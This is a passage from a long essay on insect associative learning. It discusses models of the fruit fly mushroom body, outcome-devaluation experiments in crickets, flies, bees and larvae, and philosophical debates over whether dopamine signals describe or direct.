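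A poor fit can be more informative than a good one. When Bennett and colleagues tried another learning rule in their mixed-valence model, the correlation fell to 0.55. With that rule, repeatedly activating the reward neurons alongside a smell produced only a weak memory that soon vanished, whereas real flies form strong, lasting ones. Individual experiments can also distinguish between models with similar overall scores. Silencing approach outputs only during sugar training had little effect on flies or the mixed-valence model, but greatly reduced the preference for the smell in the simpler model.

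Webb's review of 25 years of mushroom body models finds that the models haven't converged on one learning rule. An early model of a foraging bee used prediction errors. Later models mostly treated the mushroom body as a device for classifying smells and strengthened connections between neurons that were active together. More recent ones have returned to prediction errors. Evidence that flies can learn while their output neurons are silent counts against rules that require those neurons to be active. It could also count against Bennett and colleagues' model, in which the output neurons provide the prediction. However, Webb notes that experiments have produced conflicting results about how silencing these neurons affects learning.

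Webb warns that interpreting the circuit through an existing theory such as prediction error might distort researchers' understanding of it. She helped develop the incentive circuit model, so she has a stake in the alternative, but the warning seems fair. Researchers can interpret a shrinking dopamine response as learning or as a sensory neuron tiring, depending on whether they expect prediction errors.

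Gkanias and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help decide between the two. Researchers would repeatedly activate one of the output neurons that hold long-term memories while the fly smelled an odour, without any reward or punishment. If the feedback prolongs learning, the neuron's response to the odour should grow. If the feedback carries a prediction that the dopamine neurons subtract, the response should shrink.

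## Does a fly stop seeking a smell when it no longer needs the reward?

A model that stores one number for each smell can fit a fly's choices whether or not the fly expects sugar. Psychologists test for such expectations more directly with a method called outcome devaluation. They teach an animal that a cue or an action leads to a reward, make the reward less attractive, and see whether the animal still responds as before. They must devalue the reward without presenting the cue or allowing the action, and they must withhold the reward during the final test. Otherwise the animal could learn from new experience that responding is no longer worthwhile. A purely model-free learner should keep responding.

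### Levers, pellets and two conditions

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic result in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind free. The researchers then took the lever away and used lithium chloride to make the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer brought food. They pressed less if they had come to dislike the earned pellets than if they had come to dislike the free ones. Both groups had pressed the lever and been ill, so the rats must have linked pressing to the particular food it earned.

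In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Heyes and Dickinson set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge that it causes a certain outcome and on how much the animal values that outcome now. They connect the first condition with belief and the second with desire.

Devaluation tests whether an animal's behaviour depends on the present value of the reward. To test whether the animal knows what its action causes, researchers have to change the action's effect. Wayne Hershberger did this with chicks and a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick, but twice as far. A chick could reach the bowl only by walking away from it, yet the chicks kept chasing it. Their running didn't depend on what it achieved, even though running towards food looks like pursuing a goal. The same could be true of a fly that walks towards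 a smell.

Nearly all the insect experiments use cues instead of levers. When a smell is followed by water, an animal could learn either of two things. In cue-outcome learning, the smell comes to activate an internal representation of water, and the animal's response depends on how much it values water. In cue-response learning, the smell becomes connected directly to the response, and water only helps to form that connection. Mizunami gives the sea hare *Aplysia* as an example of cue-response learning. After researchers repeatedly touch its siphon gently and then stimulate its tail strongly, the touch has a stronger effect on the motor neurons that withdraw its gill.

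Devaluation can test whether an animal has learned which outcome a cue predicts. Rats that have learned that a sound predicts food become less active when they hear the sound once the food has lost its value, which fits cue-outcome learning. But some learned responses to cues survive devaluation even in rats, so sensitivity to devaluation in one case doesn't show how an animal learns in general.

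### Crickets that have drunk their fill

The most thorough insect test comes from Mizunami, Hirohata and colleagues (2019), in *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*. They kept crickets without water for three days, then held an odour near each cricket's antennae for three seconds and touched a drop of water to its mouth. Each cricket got four of these pairings, five minutes apart. A day later, the researchers let some of the crickets drink until they stopped. They then put all the crickets, including those that had not drunk, in an arena with the trained odour and another odour, and measured how long they spent at each.

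Crickets that were still thirsty preferred the trained odour, while those that had drunk their fill showed no significant preference. Control experiments indicated that drinking had not dulled their senses, slowed them down or stopped them from wanting to explore odours.

Later work supports this. *Independent operations of appetitive and aversive conditioning systems lead to simultaneous production* (2024) describes crickets that learned to associate an odour first with water and then with salty water, and kept both memories. They also learned to associate a visual pattern with that odour. After drinking their fill, they no longer acted on the water memory and responded to the pattern according to the salt memory. Satiation had therefore suppressed one memory but not the other, which sluggishness wouldn't explain.

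The result changed with longer training. After four pairings on each of three days, crickets preferred the trained odour even when they had drunk their fill. Satiation still reduced the preference at least partly when they got all twelve pairings in one day or six on each of two days. Since all three schedules contained twelve pairings, the change seems to depend on spreading them over enough days.

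A drug that blocks octopamine receptors, given before the test, had much the same effects as water. It abolished the preference after four pairings but not after three days of training, and its effect was again intermediate after the two schedules in between. Mizunami explains this with a model in which a smell promotes approach along two routes. One runs directly from the neurons for the smell to those for the response. The other goes through octopamine neurons, which signal the value of water and fall silent when the animal is sated.

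To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a cricket approaches a smell when the direct route and the octopamine route add up to at least 6. After short training each route can contribute 4, so a thirsty cricket has a total of 8 and approaches, while a sated one has only the direct route's 4 and doesn't. Long training raises the direct route to 7, so even a sated cricket approaches. The model is a sketch, and nobody has yet identified these routes by recording from the cricket's brain.

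Light had a similar effect to thirst. Crickets trained briefly in the light showed a weaker preference in the dark, while those trained over three days preferred the odour equally in light and dark. By contrast, when lever pressing becomes a habit in rats, it tends to depend more on where they learned it.

In 2021, Mizunami knew of no other animal in which longer training with a cue had removed the effect of devaluation. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* now describes another case, in rats that learned to prefer a flavour mixed with sucrose. After short training, drinking plain sucrose beforehand eliminated the preference, but after long training it made no difference. But *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* found that rats that tend to approach and touch a lever signalling food became more sensitive to devaluation with longer training, although the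 overall effect was only marginal.

Satiation can reduce a cricket's learned preference for an odour even if the cricket didn't drink during training. Ebina and Mizunami (2020), in *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets*, let thirsty crickets watch another cricket through a net. The other cricket could visit two drinking stations with different odours, one holding water and the other salty water, and it spent most of its time at the water. A day later, the observers preferred the odour of the water station, but this preference was weaker in those that had drunk their fill before the test.

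If the observers preferred the odour because they had been exposed to it for longer, drinking shouldn't have affected that preference. They had also never received water after that odour, so drinking hadn't simply strengthened their response to it. Ebina and Mizunami suggest that the crickets visit the odour to find water. Alternatively, the sight of another cricket might have acted as a substitute reward through the same system that learns about water, and satiation could have suppressed that system.

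### Sated flies and sick bees

Flies also respond significantly less to a learned odour once they have had their fill of the reward. Mizunami cites an experiment by Senapati and colleagues (2019), who found this in flies trained to associate an odour with either sugar or water. General arousal can't explain the result, because hunger mainly brings out sugar memories and thirst brings out water memories.

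Honeybees appear to show something similar. Mizunami cites a study by Lai and colleagues (2020) in which bees that had learned to associate an odour with sucrose responded less to the odour after the researchers paired sucrose with bitter quinine. The bees weren't sated, so it looks as if the odour lost its appeal because they had come to value the sugar less.

An earlier experiment shows why this needs careful controls. In *Toxic but Drank*, Ayestaran, Giurfa and de Brito Sanchez (2010) strapped bees into small tubes and trained them with four pairings of an odour and sugar. The bees learned to extend their mouthparts in response to the odour. The team then touched sugar to the bees' antennae and fed them quinine, lithium chloride or a plant toxin. Half the bees received the harmful substance after the sugar, and the other half received it at a separate time.

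When the sugar was fructose, about 85% of bees fed only water still responded to the trained odour. Bees fed the harmful substances responded less to both the odour and fructose, but the decline was the same whether or not the substance had followed the sugar. If the bees had learned that fructose tasted bad, only those fed the substance after fructose should have responded less.

Ayestaran and colleagues conclude that the bees were simply unwell. Strapped-down bees drank all the substances readily, which suggests that they didn't find the taste repellent. In a separate experiment, half the bees that drank the same dose of quinine died within three hours. The devaluation test took place 90 minutes after the last feed, so a weaker response to food isn't surprising. An experiment that uses poison to devalue a reward has to show that the animal has turned against that reward in particular.

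### Tasting the sugar again

After training, Warnecke and colleagues fed flies plain sucrose for only a few minutes. The flies weren't ill, yet they lost interest in every odour they had learned to associate with sucrose. The loss lasted at least a day, and it also occurred when the flies weren't fed the sucrose until 24 hours after training. Feeding them sucrose three hours before training had no effect, so the sucrose acts on an existing memory.

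Warnecke and colleagues call this devaluation, but it isn't quite the same as devaluing an outcome. Nothing had happened to make sucrose worse, and ordinary food, which should reduce hunger at least as much, did not affect the memory. Perhaps the flies had learned that sucrose can turn up without the odour. Rats similarly press a lever less when food also arrives without pressing, even though the food is just as good. On this interpretation, the flies still value sucrose as much as before but have changed what they expect from the odour.

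Two further results complicate that interpretation. The old memory survived if the sucrose came with a new odour, even though the old odour was again absent. It also survived if the flies tasted sucrose in the maze where they had trained. Tasting sucrose in the training location doesn't explain this, because flies trained in their home vials still lost the preference when they tasted sucrose there. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that how much sugar a fly expects in a given place may determine whether the memory changes.

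The researchers also looked for the circuit responsible for the loss but didn't find it. Silencing the Kenyon cells while the flies tasted the sucrose didn't prevent the loss, and neither did silencing octopamine neurons, serotonin neurons or the PD2 neurons of the lateral horn. The mechanism may lie outside the mushroom body. Until researchers find it, the experiment is only weak evidence that a fly follows the smell because of what that sugar is worth to it.

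Another experiment resembles devaluation but can't test it. In *Ingestion of artificial sweeteners leads to caloric frustration memory in Drosophila*, Musso, Lampin-Saint-Amaux and colleagues (2017) let starved flies spend a minute eating L-glucose, a sugar that tastes sweet but that flies can't digest. A day later, the team paired an odour with L-glucose, and these flies learned less about the odour than flies that hadn't eaten the sugar before. Adding a tasteless nutrient to the L-glucose prevented the effect, so the flies seem to have learned that this sweetness doesn't bring energy.

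That is a real change in how the fly's brain treats a reward, but the flies ate the L-glucose before they had any memory linking an odour to it. Their PAM neurons later responded less to sugar, so the sugar may have been a weaker teaching signal and produced a weaker memory. A fly with only cue-response learning would then also form a weaker memory. For a devaluation test, Musso and colleagues would have had to train the flies first and let them discover the missing energy afterwards.

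### Larvae that already have what they learned about

Fruit fly larvae provide some of the best evidence for expectation, although the experiment varied the sugar available to them rather than their desire for it. In *Outcome expectations drive learned behaviour in larval Drosophila* (2006), Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel trained larvae on dishes of jelly by pairing an odour with sugar. The larvae then crawled towards the odour on a sugar-free dish, but not on a dish with as much sugar as the training dish.

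By contrast, larvae that had learned to associate an odour with quinine, a punishment, avoided the odour when there was quinine in the test dish, but not on a plain dish. So larvae acted on what they had learned only when doing so could improve their situation, by leading them to sugar when they had none or away from quinine when it was present.

This rules out the simplest kind of cue-response learning, in which the odour triggers crawling regardless of circumstances. But the larva need not expect sugar specifically, because a circuit could compare how good the current situation is with how good the odour predicts it will be. *Reversal learning in Drosophila larvae* shows, with similar odours and tastes, that larvae change their preferences when the odours swap outcomes. That change takes new training, so it is evidence of flexible learning but doesn't establish what the larvae expect.

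In *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila* (2015), Schleyer and colleagues trained larvae to associate an odour with either fructose or aspartic acid, an amino acid that larvae also find rewarding. Larvae trained with fructose stopped approaching the odour when the test dish contained fructose, but still approached it when the dish contained aspartic acid. The reverse was true of larvae trained with aspartic acid. A single number for how good each reward is wouldn't produce this result, so something in the larva's brain must distinguish the rewards during the test.

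### A gate instead of an expectation

A simpler explanation for why a sated insect ignores a smell is that its memory just links the smell to approach, and hunger or thirst gates whether that link affects behaviour. The sated insect would then stay put without its brain having computed that food is no longer worth having.

Flies have something like this gate. In *A neural circuit mechanism integrating motivational state with memory expression in Drosophila*, Krashes, DasGupta and colleagues studied neurons that release neuropeptide F, a relative of a hunger signal in mammals. Stimulating these neurons made well-fed flies act on a food memory as if they were starving. The signal works through six dopamine neurons that reach the mushroom body. In the model, as Das and colleagues explain it, these dopamine neurons are continually active in a fed fly and keep the sugar memory from guiding its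 behavior. Hunger inhibits the neurons, which allows the fly to act on the memory.

These dopamine neurons are among those that mostly signal punishment, so the fly's brain appears to reuse part of its punishment system to control when it acts on a memory of reward. This doesn't seem to require the odour to bring back the taste or any other property of the sugar.

Other findings are also consistent with a gate. Das and colleagues cite work by Gruber and colleagues in which drinking a very concentrated solution suppressed the sugar memory even when the solution had no food value. The flies were as short of energy as before, so they shouldn't have lost interest if they were judging what sugar was worth to them. *Gliotransmission of D-serine promotes thirst-directed behaviors in Drosophila* reports that flies trained with water showed a memory for the odour the next day only if they were fed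 D-serine after training. Certain support cells in the brain release this molecule. D-serine also made flies drink more but didn't attract them to water vapour, so the fly's brain seems to control these behaviours separately.

How the gate works is less settled. *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states* compared fed, hungry and thirsty flies that weren't smelling or tasting anything in particular. It found no significant differences in the dopamine neurons' activity or in their levels of an enzyme needed to make dopamine. This doesn't fit well with the idea that hunger constantly quietens some of these neurons. Hunger might instead change how they respond to an odour.

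Flies keep hunger and thirst separate, which two gates could explain but a single gate for all appetites can't. The signalling molecule leucokinin inhibits two types of dopamine neuron in the mushroom body, which lets flies act on a water memory. It also activates other dopamine neurons there, which helps flies act on a sugar memory.

The cricket results can be interpreted the same way. Mizunami describes the response after short training as guided by an expectation of water. But in the model, the expectation consists of activity in octopamine neurons, which satiation turns off. Those neurons could represent water and its value, or they could be the gate. The experiments with satiation and the drug would give the same results in either case.

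An experiment on rats suggests one way to test whether hunger simply gates an action or whether the animal acts on how much it values the reward. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them when they were well fed. They kept pressing, unless they had previously eaten that food while full. If hunger had simply gated the action, this earlier experience should have made no difference. It seems the rats had to learn that the food was less enjoyable when they weren't hungry. Butlin's distinction between hunger and desire relies on this sort of finding.

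A comparable test in crickets would be to relieve their thirst without letting them drink, for example by injecting fluid. Mizunami's crickets had drunk water as it lost its appeal, so they had a chance to learn its new value. If an injection abolished the preference as fully as drinking did, that would suggest thirst acts directly on the response. If the preference survived the injection, that would be much more surprising, and would count strongly in favour of a learned value for water.

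### One odour for each of two sugars

To distinguish a gate from an expectation, researchers would need two odours, two rewards and a way to devalue only one reward. The obvious experiment would train hungry, thirsty flies to associate octanol with sugar and methylcyclohexanol with water, then let them drink as much water as they like before choosing between the odours. If they chose octanol, satiation wouldn't simply have reduced their interest in everything.

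Several studies come close to this design. In *Associative learning and locust feeding* (1990), Simpson and White gave young locusts two foods for two days, one without protein and the other without digestible carbohydrate, each with its own odour. The locusts then ate only one of the foods for four hours, with neither odour present. Afterwards, their response to the odours depended specifically on how short of protein they were. Das and colleagues describe related experiments in which locusts and cockroaches chose the colour or odour that had accompanied the nutrient they now lacked.

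These insects chose as an animal with expectations would, and the locusts did so without experiencing the odours while their needs were changing. But a separate gate for each need would produce the same choices. Insects have needed protein, carbohydrate and water for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for a gate for each to have evolved.

A better design uses two rewards that meet the same need. Suppose hungry flies learn that octanol comes with one sugar and methylcyclohexanol with another, equally nutritious and equally attractive. The flies then taste both sugars again with neither odour present, and the experimenters make one sugar unpleasant, the first for half the flies and the second for the other half. The flies then choose between the odours in a maze with no food. Hunger affects both sugars equally, so a hunger gate would not make the flies prefer either odour.

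| What happens after training | One gate for all appetites | A gate for each need | Expectation of a particular reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty crickets trained with water drink their fill | They lose the preference | They lose the preference | They lose the preference |
| Hungry, thirsty flies trained with sugar and water drink their fill | Both smells lose appeal | Only the water smell loses appeal | Only the water smell loses appeal |
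| Hungry flies trained with two sugars find that one has turned bad | Both smells keep equal appeal | Both smells keep equal appeal | The smell of the spoiled sugar loses appeal |

Most of the methods needed to test this already exist. Musso and colleagues found that experience with L-glucose didn't reduce learning about arabinose, so flies can tell some sugars apart. Researchers could add sorbitol to make both nutritious. Das and colleagues describe flies that learned to avoid an odour after it came with food containing a gut pathogen they couldn't taste, which suggests that illness could also make a sugar less attractive to them. Crickets might be even easier to work with, because *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus* reports that they learned to avoid sucrose in this way.

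The design also deals with two problems from the earlier experiments. A sick fly might respond less to everything, as the bees did, but that wouldn't make it choose one odour over the other. Every fly tastes both sugars again, so the loss that Warnecke and colleagues found should affect both memories. The experimenters would have to check that flies now eat less of the spoiled sugar, since otherwise an unchanged choice would be uninformative.

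If the flies avoided the smell paired with a sugar that had made them ill, one could still propose a separate gate for each sugar. But a gate that shuts because this fly became ill from arabinose yesterday couldn't be innate. It would have to depend on what the fly had learned about each sugar's value, and the smell would have to be linked to the right sugar's gate. Such a gate would do the same job as an outcome representation, so the two accounts may differ only in name.

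One alternative explanation would remain. Tasting the sugar again might remind the fly of the smell paired with it, and the fly might then connect the smell itself with being ill. This would still show a link between that smell and that sugar, but the link would run from sugar to smell, so the fly wouldn't need to think ahead to the sugar when it smelled octanol in the maze. Researchers could check by recording from the neurons that represent smells while the fly tastes the sugar.

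### Smells and actions

A clear result in the two-sugar experiment would show that a smell makes the fly expect a certain sugar, and that the sugar's current value affects whether the fly approaches. It wouldn't show that the fly knows approaching will get it the sugar, which is one of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions. Expecting something good might trigger approach automatically, as seeing the food bowl made Hershberger's chicks run.

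In the standard training, the fly's actions don't affect what happens, but in other experiments flies have learned from the results of their own actions. Reinhard Wolf and Martin Heisenberg (1991) attached a flying fly to a device that measured its attempts to turn. Whenever it tried to turn in one direction, say left, a beam of heat came on, with no change in what the fly could see. The fly soon made mostly right turns, and kept doing so after the heat was switched off for good. In another apparatus, a fly walks in a small dark chamber that heats up whenever the fly enters one half, and it learns to stay in the other half.

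Flies don't seem to need the mushroom body for either task. It may instead hold this kind of learning back. In *Mushroom bodies regulate habit formation in Drosophila* (2009), Björn Brembs trained flies in a setup where both colour and turning direction predicted heat. When the colours were removed, flies trained for sixteen minutes preferred one turning direction, but flies trained for eight minutes did not. Flies with part of the mushroom body silenced showed the preference after only eight minutes.

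Brembs calls the result of the longer training a habit, which recalls the crickets' behavior after three days, but the evidence is different. The crickets kept responding after water had lost its value. Brembs showed that flies carried a turning preference into a new situation, but nobody tested whether they would stop turning if the heat were made less unpleasant.

An animal can learn from the results of an action without knowing what they are. Heat could simply weaken whatever tendency produced the last turn. In 1962 Adrian Horridge showed that even headless cockroaches learn to keep a leg raised if lowering it brings a shock. Cockroaches that received the same shocks regardless of their leg's position didn't learn this, so the learning depended on the link between the leg's position and the shocks. But few people would say that a headless cockroach raises its leg because it believes this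 will prevent a shock.

The missing experiment would give a tethered fly one sugar for turning left and another for turning right, with no visual cue for which way to turn. The experimenters would then make one sugar unappealing while the fly couldn't turn, and later let it turn again without any reward. If it turned less often in the direction that used to bring that sugar, its action would depend on both which sugar it expected and how much it now valued that sugar. To test whether the fly knows that turning causes the sugar to arrive, they could also give one of the sugars just as often when it didn't turn. A goal-directed fly should stop turning for that sugar, even if it still liked it. Nobody appears to have done this with flies, and it would be difficult because the fly would have to learn two actions and remember which sugar each one brought.

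## Does the dopamine signal describe or direct?

Devaluation experiments test what a whole animal expects. Neuroscientists also assign meanings to signals inside the animal, as when they write that a neuron signals reward, but they rarely explain what gives its firing that meaning. Philosophers have several theories about this, which lead to different conclusions about the fly.

Suppose a hungry fly smells octanol and tastes sugar, and its PAM dopamine neurons fire a burst. The burst might mean "sugar is here", "better than predicted" or "change this connection". The first two contents are descriptive, meaning they can be true or false, while the third is directive, meaning it can be satisfied or unsatisfied. Desires have directive content, so a signal that only described something couldn't be a desire. If the burst is directive, we also need to know what it directs.

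### What gives a signal its content

In the simplest theories, a signal's content depends on what the signal correlates with. According to Fred Dretske, a burst carries the information that sugar is present only if sugar is certain given the burst. PAM neurons also respond to vinegar and movement, so their bursts would rarely meet this standard. In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor discusses a less strict theory by Brian Skyrms, in which a signal's content is how it changes the probability of each possible state of the world.

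Suppose sugar is present half the time, and a dopamine burst raises the probability to 90%. Skyrms measures each change as the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, which gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85, for sugar and log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32, for no sugar. Peter Godfrey-Smith objects that an animal needs to know how likely sugar is now, not how much the probability has changed. Figdor replies that the change is enough for a brain that already predicts its input. Godfrey-Smith's view fits reading the burst as "sugar is here", while Figdor's fits reading it as "better than predicted".

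However, the dopamine burst correlates with sugar, sweetness and the firing of taste neurons, and these correlations alone don't show which of the three it represents.

In function-based theories, whether a signal describes or directs depends on how other parts of the system use it. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, describe a sender that produces a signal and a receiver that adjusts its behaviour in response. Evolution or learning has favoured the pair because of some effect the receiver helps produce. The receiver can't respond directly to the relevant state of the world, but it does better by responding to the signal. The signal describes the state that explains this success and directs the receiver to produce the effect.

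In the fly, the PAM neurons are the sender, and the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons are the nearest receiver. Dopamine weakens the active connections, so the directive content would be roughly "weaken". The descriptive content is the condition under which weakening them helps the fly. It helps when food comes with the smell, because the fly can then find more food by following the smell later. On this theory the burst means "food is here", and it is false when the fly tastes the non-nutritious sugar arabinose.

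### A signal about an expectation

The reading "better than predicted" is more complicated, because it mentions a prediction. Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that an error signal of this kind represents something about another representation. The argument has four steps:

1. A learner stores an expectation of how much reward an action brings on average. This is a representation, because it can be too high or too low.
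2. The error signal depends on the difference between this expectation and the reward received, and the learner uses the signal to revise the expectation.
3. The signal is therefore correct only if the expectation differs from the current reward by the amount signalled.
4. A signal is a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation.

Step 4 requires the signal to be about a representation's content, not just about the representation. A remark that a price tag came from a cheap printer is about a representation but not its content, whereas a remark that the price is lower than last week's is about the content. Shea thinks error signals are like the second remark, and that they also have directive content, which is to revise the expectation up or down in proportion to the error.

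Shea's expectations concern actions, while those in most fly models concern smells, but the argument works in the same way. The delta rule shows why the signal must be about the fly's stored expectation as well as the sugar. Suppose octanol always comes with sugar worth 8, and after one trial the fly expects 4. The second drop produces an error of 4, and on Shea's reading this signal is true, because the stored expectation is 4 too low. A critic might read the signal as being only about sugar, with a meaning like "this is more than octanol usually brings". The signal would then be false even though learning is going well, since the second drop is what octanol usually brings and what it has brought this fly before.

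A more stubborn critic could say that the signal reflects a difference between two levels of neural activity, whatever those levels represent. This is harder to answer. Shea can point out that the difference is useful to the animal only because one level stands for expected reward and the other for actual reward. But this won't persuade anyone who doubts that the stored expectation is a representation.

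Figdor accepts that error signals have content but calls them evaluations, not representations. An error signal has neither the direction of fit of a belief nor that of a desire, because its function is to register how badly something else matches the world. It can still be inaccurate: if the true difference is 4, a signal of 6 is too high and a signal of 3 is too low. The distinction seems less deep than Figdor suggests, since a thermometer reading can also be too high or too low by some amount, and it still represents the temperature.

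This applies to the fly only if its dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, which is unsettled. The Transmitter reports that some neuroscientists now argue that, even in mammals, dopamine signals salience, novelty or a kind of learning that works backwards from rewards. In the model by Bennett and colleagues, the error is the difference in activity between a reward unit and a punishment unit. If the fly works this way, a burst in the PAM neurons alone doesn't mean "better than predicted", because the error depends on the activity of both groups.

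### Describing and directing at once

The burst could both describe and direct, which would make it what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation. An example is the hen's call that means both "here's food" and "come here and eat". Such a signal leads directly to a response, without inference from separate beliefs and desires.

Dopamine fits this pattern well. The connection weakens when dopamine arrives, without combining a fact about food with a separate goal. The burst would then mean both "food is here" and "weaken this connection". Millikan (2002), in *A theory of representation to complement TEC*, adds that even the most primitive representations are mostly about things at a distance from the animal's sense organs. On that view, the burst is more likely to describe food than the firing of taste neurons.

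Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if function-based theories give simple signals both descriptive and directive content, they must give both to every representation. If so, having both does not distinguish dopamine from other representations. The useful part of Millikan's idea would be the contrast between signals that lead straight to a response and signals that an animal must combine with others before it can act. Dopamine in the mushroom body clearly belongs to the first group.

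### Triggers and representations

All of this assumes that the burst is a representation. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks what a directive state must do to count as a representation. When a motoneuron fires, a muscle contracts, but Ward sees no need to say that the firing represents a command to contract. For Ward, the firing is a trigger, a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour, and a causal explanation is enough.

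For Ward, a directive state is a representation if it meets two conditions. First, it must be able to bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get a missing ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Similarly, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex can lead the monkey to grasp an object, whatever the object's shape and wherever the hand starts. Second, the state must make a specific contribution, which means roughly that small changes in it produce small changes in the outcome. Without this second condition, the brain activity that keeps someone balanced while throwing a ball would represent throwing.

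By this standard, the dopamine burst looks like a trigger. If the outcome is a weaker connection, the burst has only one way of producing it. If the outcome is instead reaching octanol, a fly can do that by many routes, but the burst is over before the fly sets out, and other parts of the brain find the route. The burst also isn't specific to octanol, since it would have made another smell attractive if the fly had been smelling that one.

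Philosophers who study signalling games often use nearly the opposite test, calling a signal directive if the receiver always responds to it in the same way and descriptive if the response varies with the situation. By this test the burst is strongly directive. Ward replies that the test sorts representations into kinds but can't show that something is a representation. A heartbeat, for example, always moves the blood without instructing it to move.

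One problem for Ward's account is deciding how finely to divide behaviours. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute count as different behaviours, the heart has several ways to circulate blood and counts as a representation after all. Ward suggests letting the purpose of the explanation decide, or counting behaviours as different only if the system that uses the signal treats them differently. Ward admits that the first option makes representation relative to what we are trying to explain, and that the second may be circular. The conclusion about dopamine seems fairly secure either way, because weakening one connection isn't a different method from weakening another.

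Ward's account covers only directive content, so the burst could still describe something.

### What the output neurons might mean

An output neuron's activity could mean "this odour predicts good" or "approach". Neither reading fits a single neuron very well, because learning changes the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. That balance is the best candidate for a signal that means "this odour predicts good".

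One way to choose between the readings is to look at where hunger acts. It seems to act through dopamine neurons inside the mushroom body, before the signal leaves it. If so, the balance that octanol produces already reflects what the fly needs now, which makes "approach" the better reading. If octanol instead produced the same balance in hungry and fed flies, and hunger affected only what happened afterwards, the balance would look like a prediction that the fly could act on or ignore. Recording the output neurons' responses to a trained smell in hungry and fed flies would test this directly.

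Evidence from larvae also suggests that learned signals combine into instructions. *Common microbehavioral "footprint" of two distinct classes of conditioned aversion* compared larvae that avoided an odour because it predicted quinine with larvae that avoided it because it predicted a lack of sugar. Both groups moved in much the same way, sweeping their heads from side to side more often when heading towards the odour and directing most of these sweeps away from it. The two predictions seem to lead to the same instruction to avoid the odour, though the signals could still differ at earlier stages of processing in the brain.

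Output neurons also do better than dopamine neurons on Ward's test. When Aso, Sitaraman and colleagues activated output neurons that repel flies, the flies turned back from the light at different moments and in different directions. They reached one outcome through several movements, but the variation might just be noise. The evidence would be stronger if the flies adjusted to an obstacle. Researchers could block the usual way out, or disable one leg, and see whether activating the same neurons still got the flies away from the light.

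Carolyn Price has suggested a different standard, that a movement calls for directive content if it serves different goals on different occasions. A fly's walk upwind can lead to sugar or to water, so it would probably meet this standard. Ward objects that a bacterium's flagellum, the whip-like tail it swims with, serves both feeding and escape, and might do so without any representation inside the bacterium.

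### What would count as a mistake

If a signal has content, it must be possible for it to be wrong. Experimenters probably produce wrong signals whenever they activate dopamine neurons artificially. If activity in the neurons that signal punishment normally means "something bad is here", that signal is wrong when light activates the neurons without any shock.

The table applies each interpretation of the reward burst to a fly smelling octanol. In every row but the second, the fly has not yet learned about the smell.

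| What happens | "Food is here" | "Better than predicted" | "Weaken this connection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fly tastes its first drop of sugar | True | True | Satisfied |
| It fully expects the sugar, but the burst is as large as ever | True | False | Satisfied |
| Light activates its sugar-sensing neurons | False | True | Satisfied |
| Light activates its PAM neurons directly | False | False | Satisfied |
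| It tastes sugar but lacks a working dopamine receptor | True | True | Unsatisfied |

In the third row, the error signal is correct on Shea's account, even though the fly gets no sugar. The signal compares the expectation with the feedback that reaches the learner, and this feedback was better than expected. The mistake happened earlier, in the taste neurons. When light activates the PAM neurons directly, there is no such feedback, so the error signal itself is wrong.

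The second row connects the philosophy to experiments. If PAM bursts stayed just as large however well a fly predicted its sugar, it would be more sensible to stop reading them as "better than predicted" than to keep that reading and call the bursts nearly always false. The reading would no longer help to explain why the fly's learning succeeds.

Das and colleagues trained flies with a balanced mixture of sugar and DEET, and the flies learned about both ingredients. This creates another difficulty for the view that the dopamine signal describes something. If the reward burst meant that the whole meal was better than predicted, it would be false in these flies, even though their neurons were working normally. It must mean something narrower, perhaps that one part of the meal is good.

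The wiring also supports a modest reading. Feedback from output neurons could let the PAM neurons signal "better than predicted", but some of it seems to prolong the reward signal instead. Different rewards activate overlapping groups of PAM neurons, so "something good is here" is a safer description of most bursts than "sugar is here". The directive reading, "weaken this connection", fits the anatomy best, but mainly because it restates what dopamine does at that connection.

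### Doing without content

A sceptic can explain the whole sequence, from the taste of sugar to the weakened connection, without mentioning representational content. Each step causes the next whether or not the dopamine burst is accurate.

William Ramsey, whose work prompted Ward's question, argues that responding reliably to something isn't enough to represent it. The immune system responds reliably to infections, but we don't say that its job is to represent them. In a reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea reports a related objection from Frances Egan, who argues that his broader theory gives content no explanatory role.

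Defenders of representational content say that it explains why behaviour succeeds or fails. Flies that learn from dopamine find food when a smell and food go together, and search in vain when an experimenter has separated them. Pain and Mann hold that we can't fully explain the receiver's success without citing a relation between the signal and the world. A sceptic can accept that this relation exists and that natural selection has exploited it, but call it a correlation rather than a representation.

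The sceptic seems to be right about the directive reading of the burst, because "dopamine directs the connection to weaken" adds nothing to "dopamine weakens the connection". The descriptive reading is more useful because it groups arabinose and artificial activation as cases in which the fly learns something false. But one could also describe these as cases in which the learning system failed to do its job.

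### Changing a connection and wanting sugar

Even if the burst directs the connection to change, it doesn't direct in the way a desire does. A desire for sugar is satisfied when the fly eats sugar, whereas an instruction to weaken a connection is satisfied as soon as the connection weakens, even if the fly never finds sugar again. The burst also comes when the fly is already tasting sugar, and a signal to seek sugar would be of little use then.

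In Millikan's theory, a signal can have further functions, as the hen's call also serves to nourish the chicks, but a further function doesn't thereby become part of the signal's instruction. A blueprint for a ladder directs builders to make a ladder, even if the owner wants it for picking apples. So even if the burst's purpose in weakening the connection is to get the fly to food, its instruction need not include getting the fly to food.

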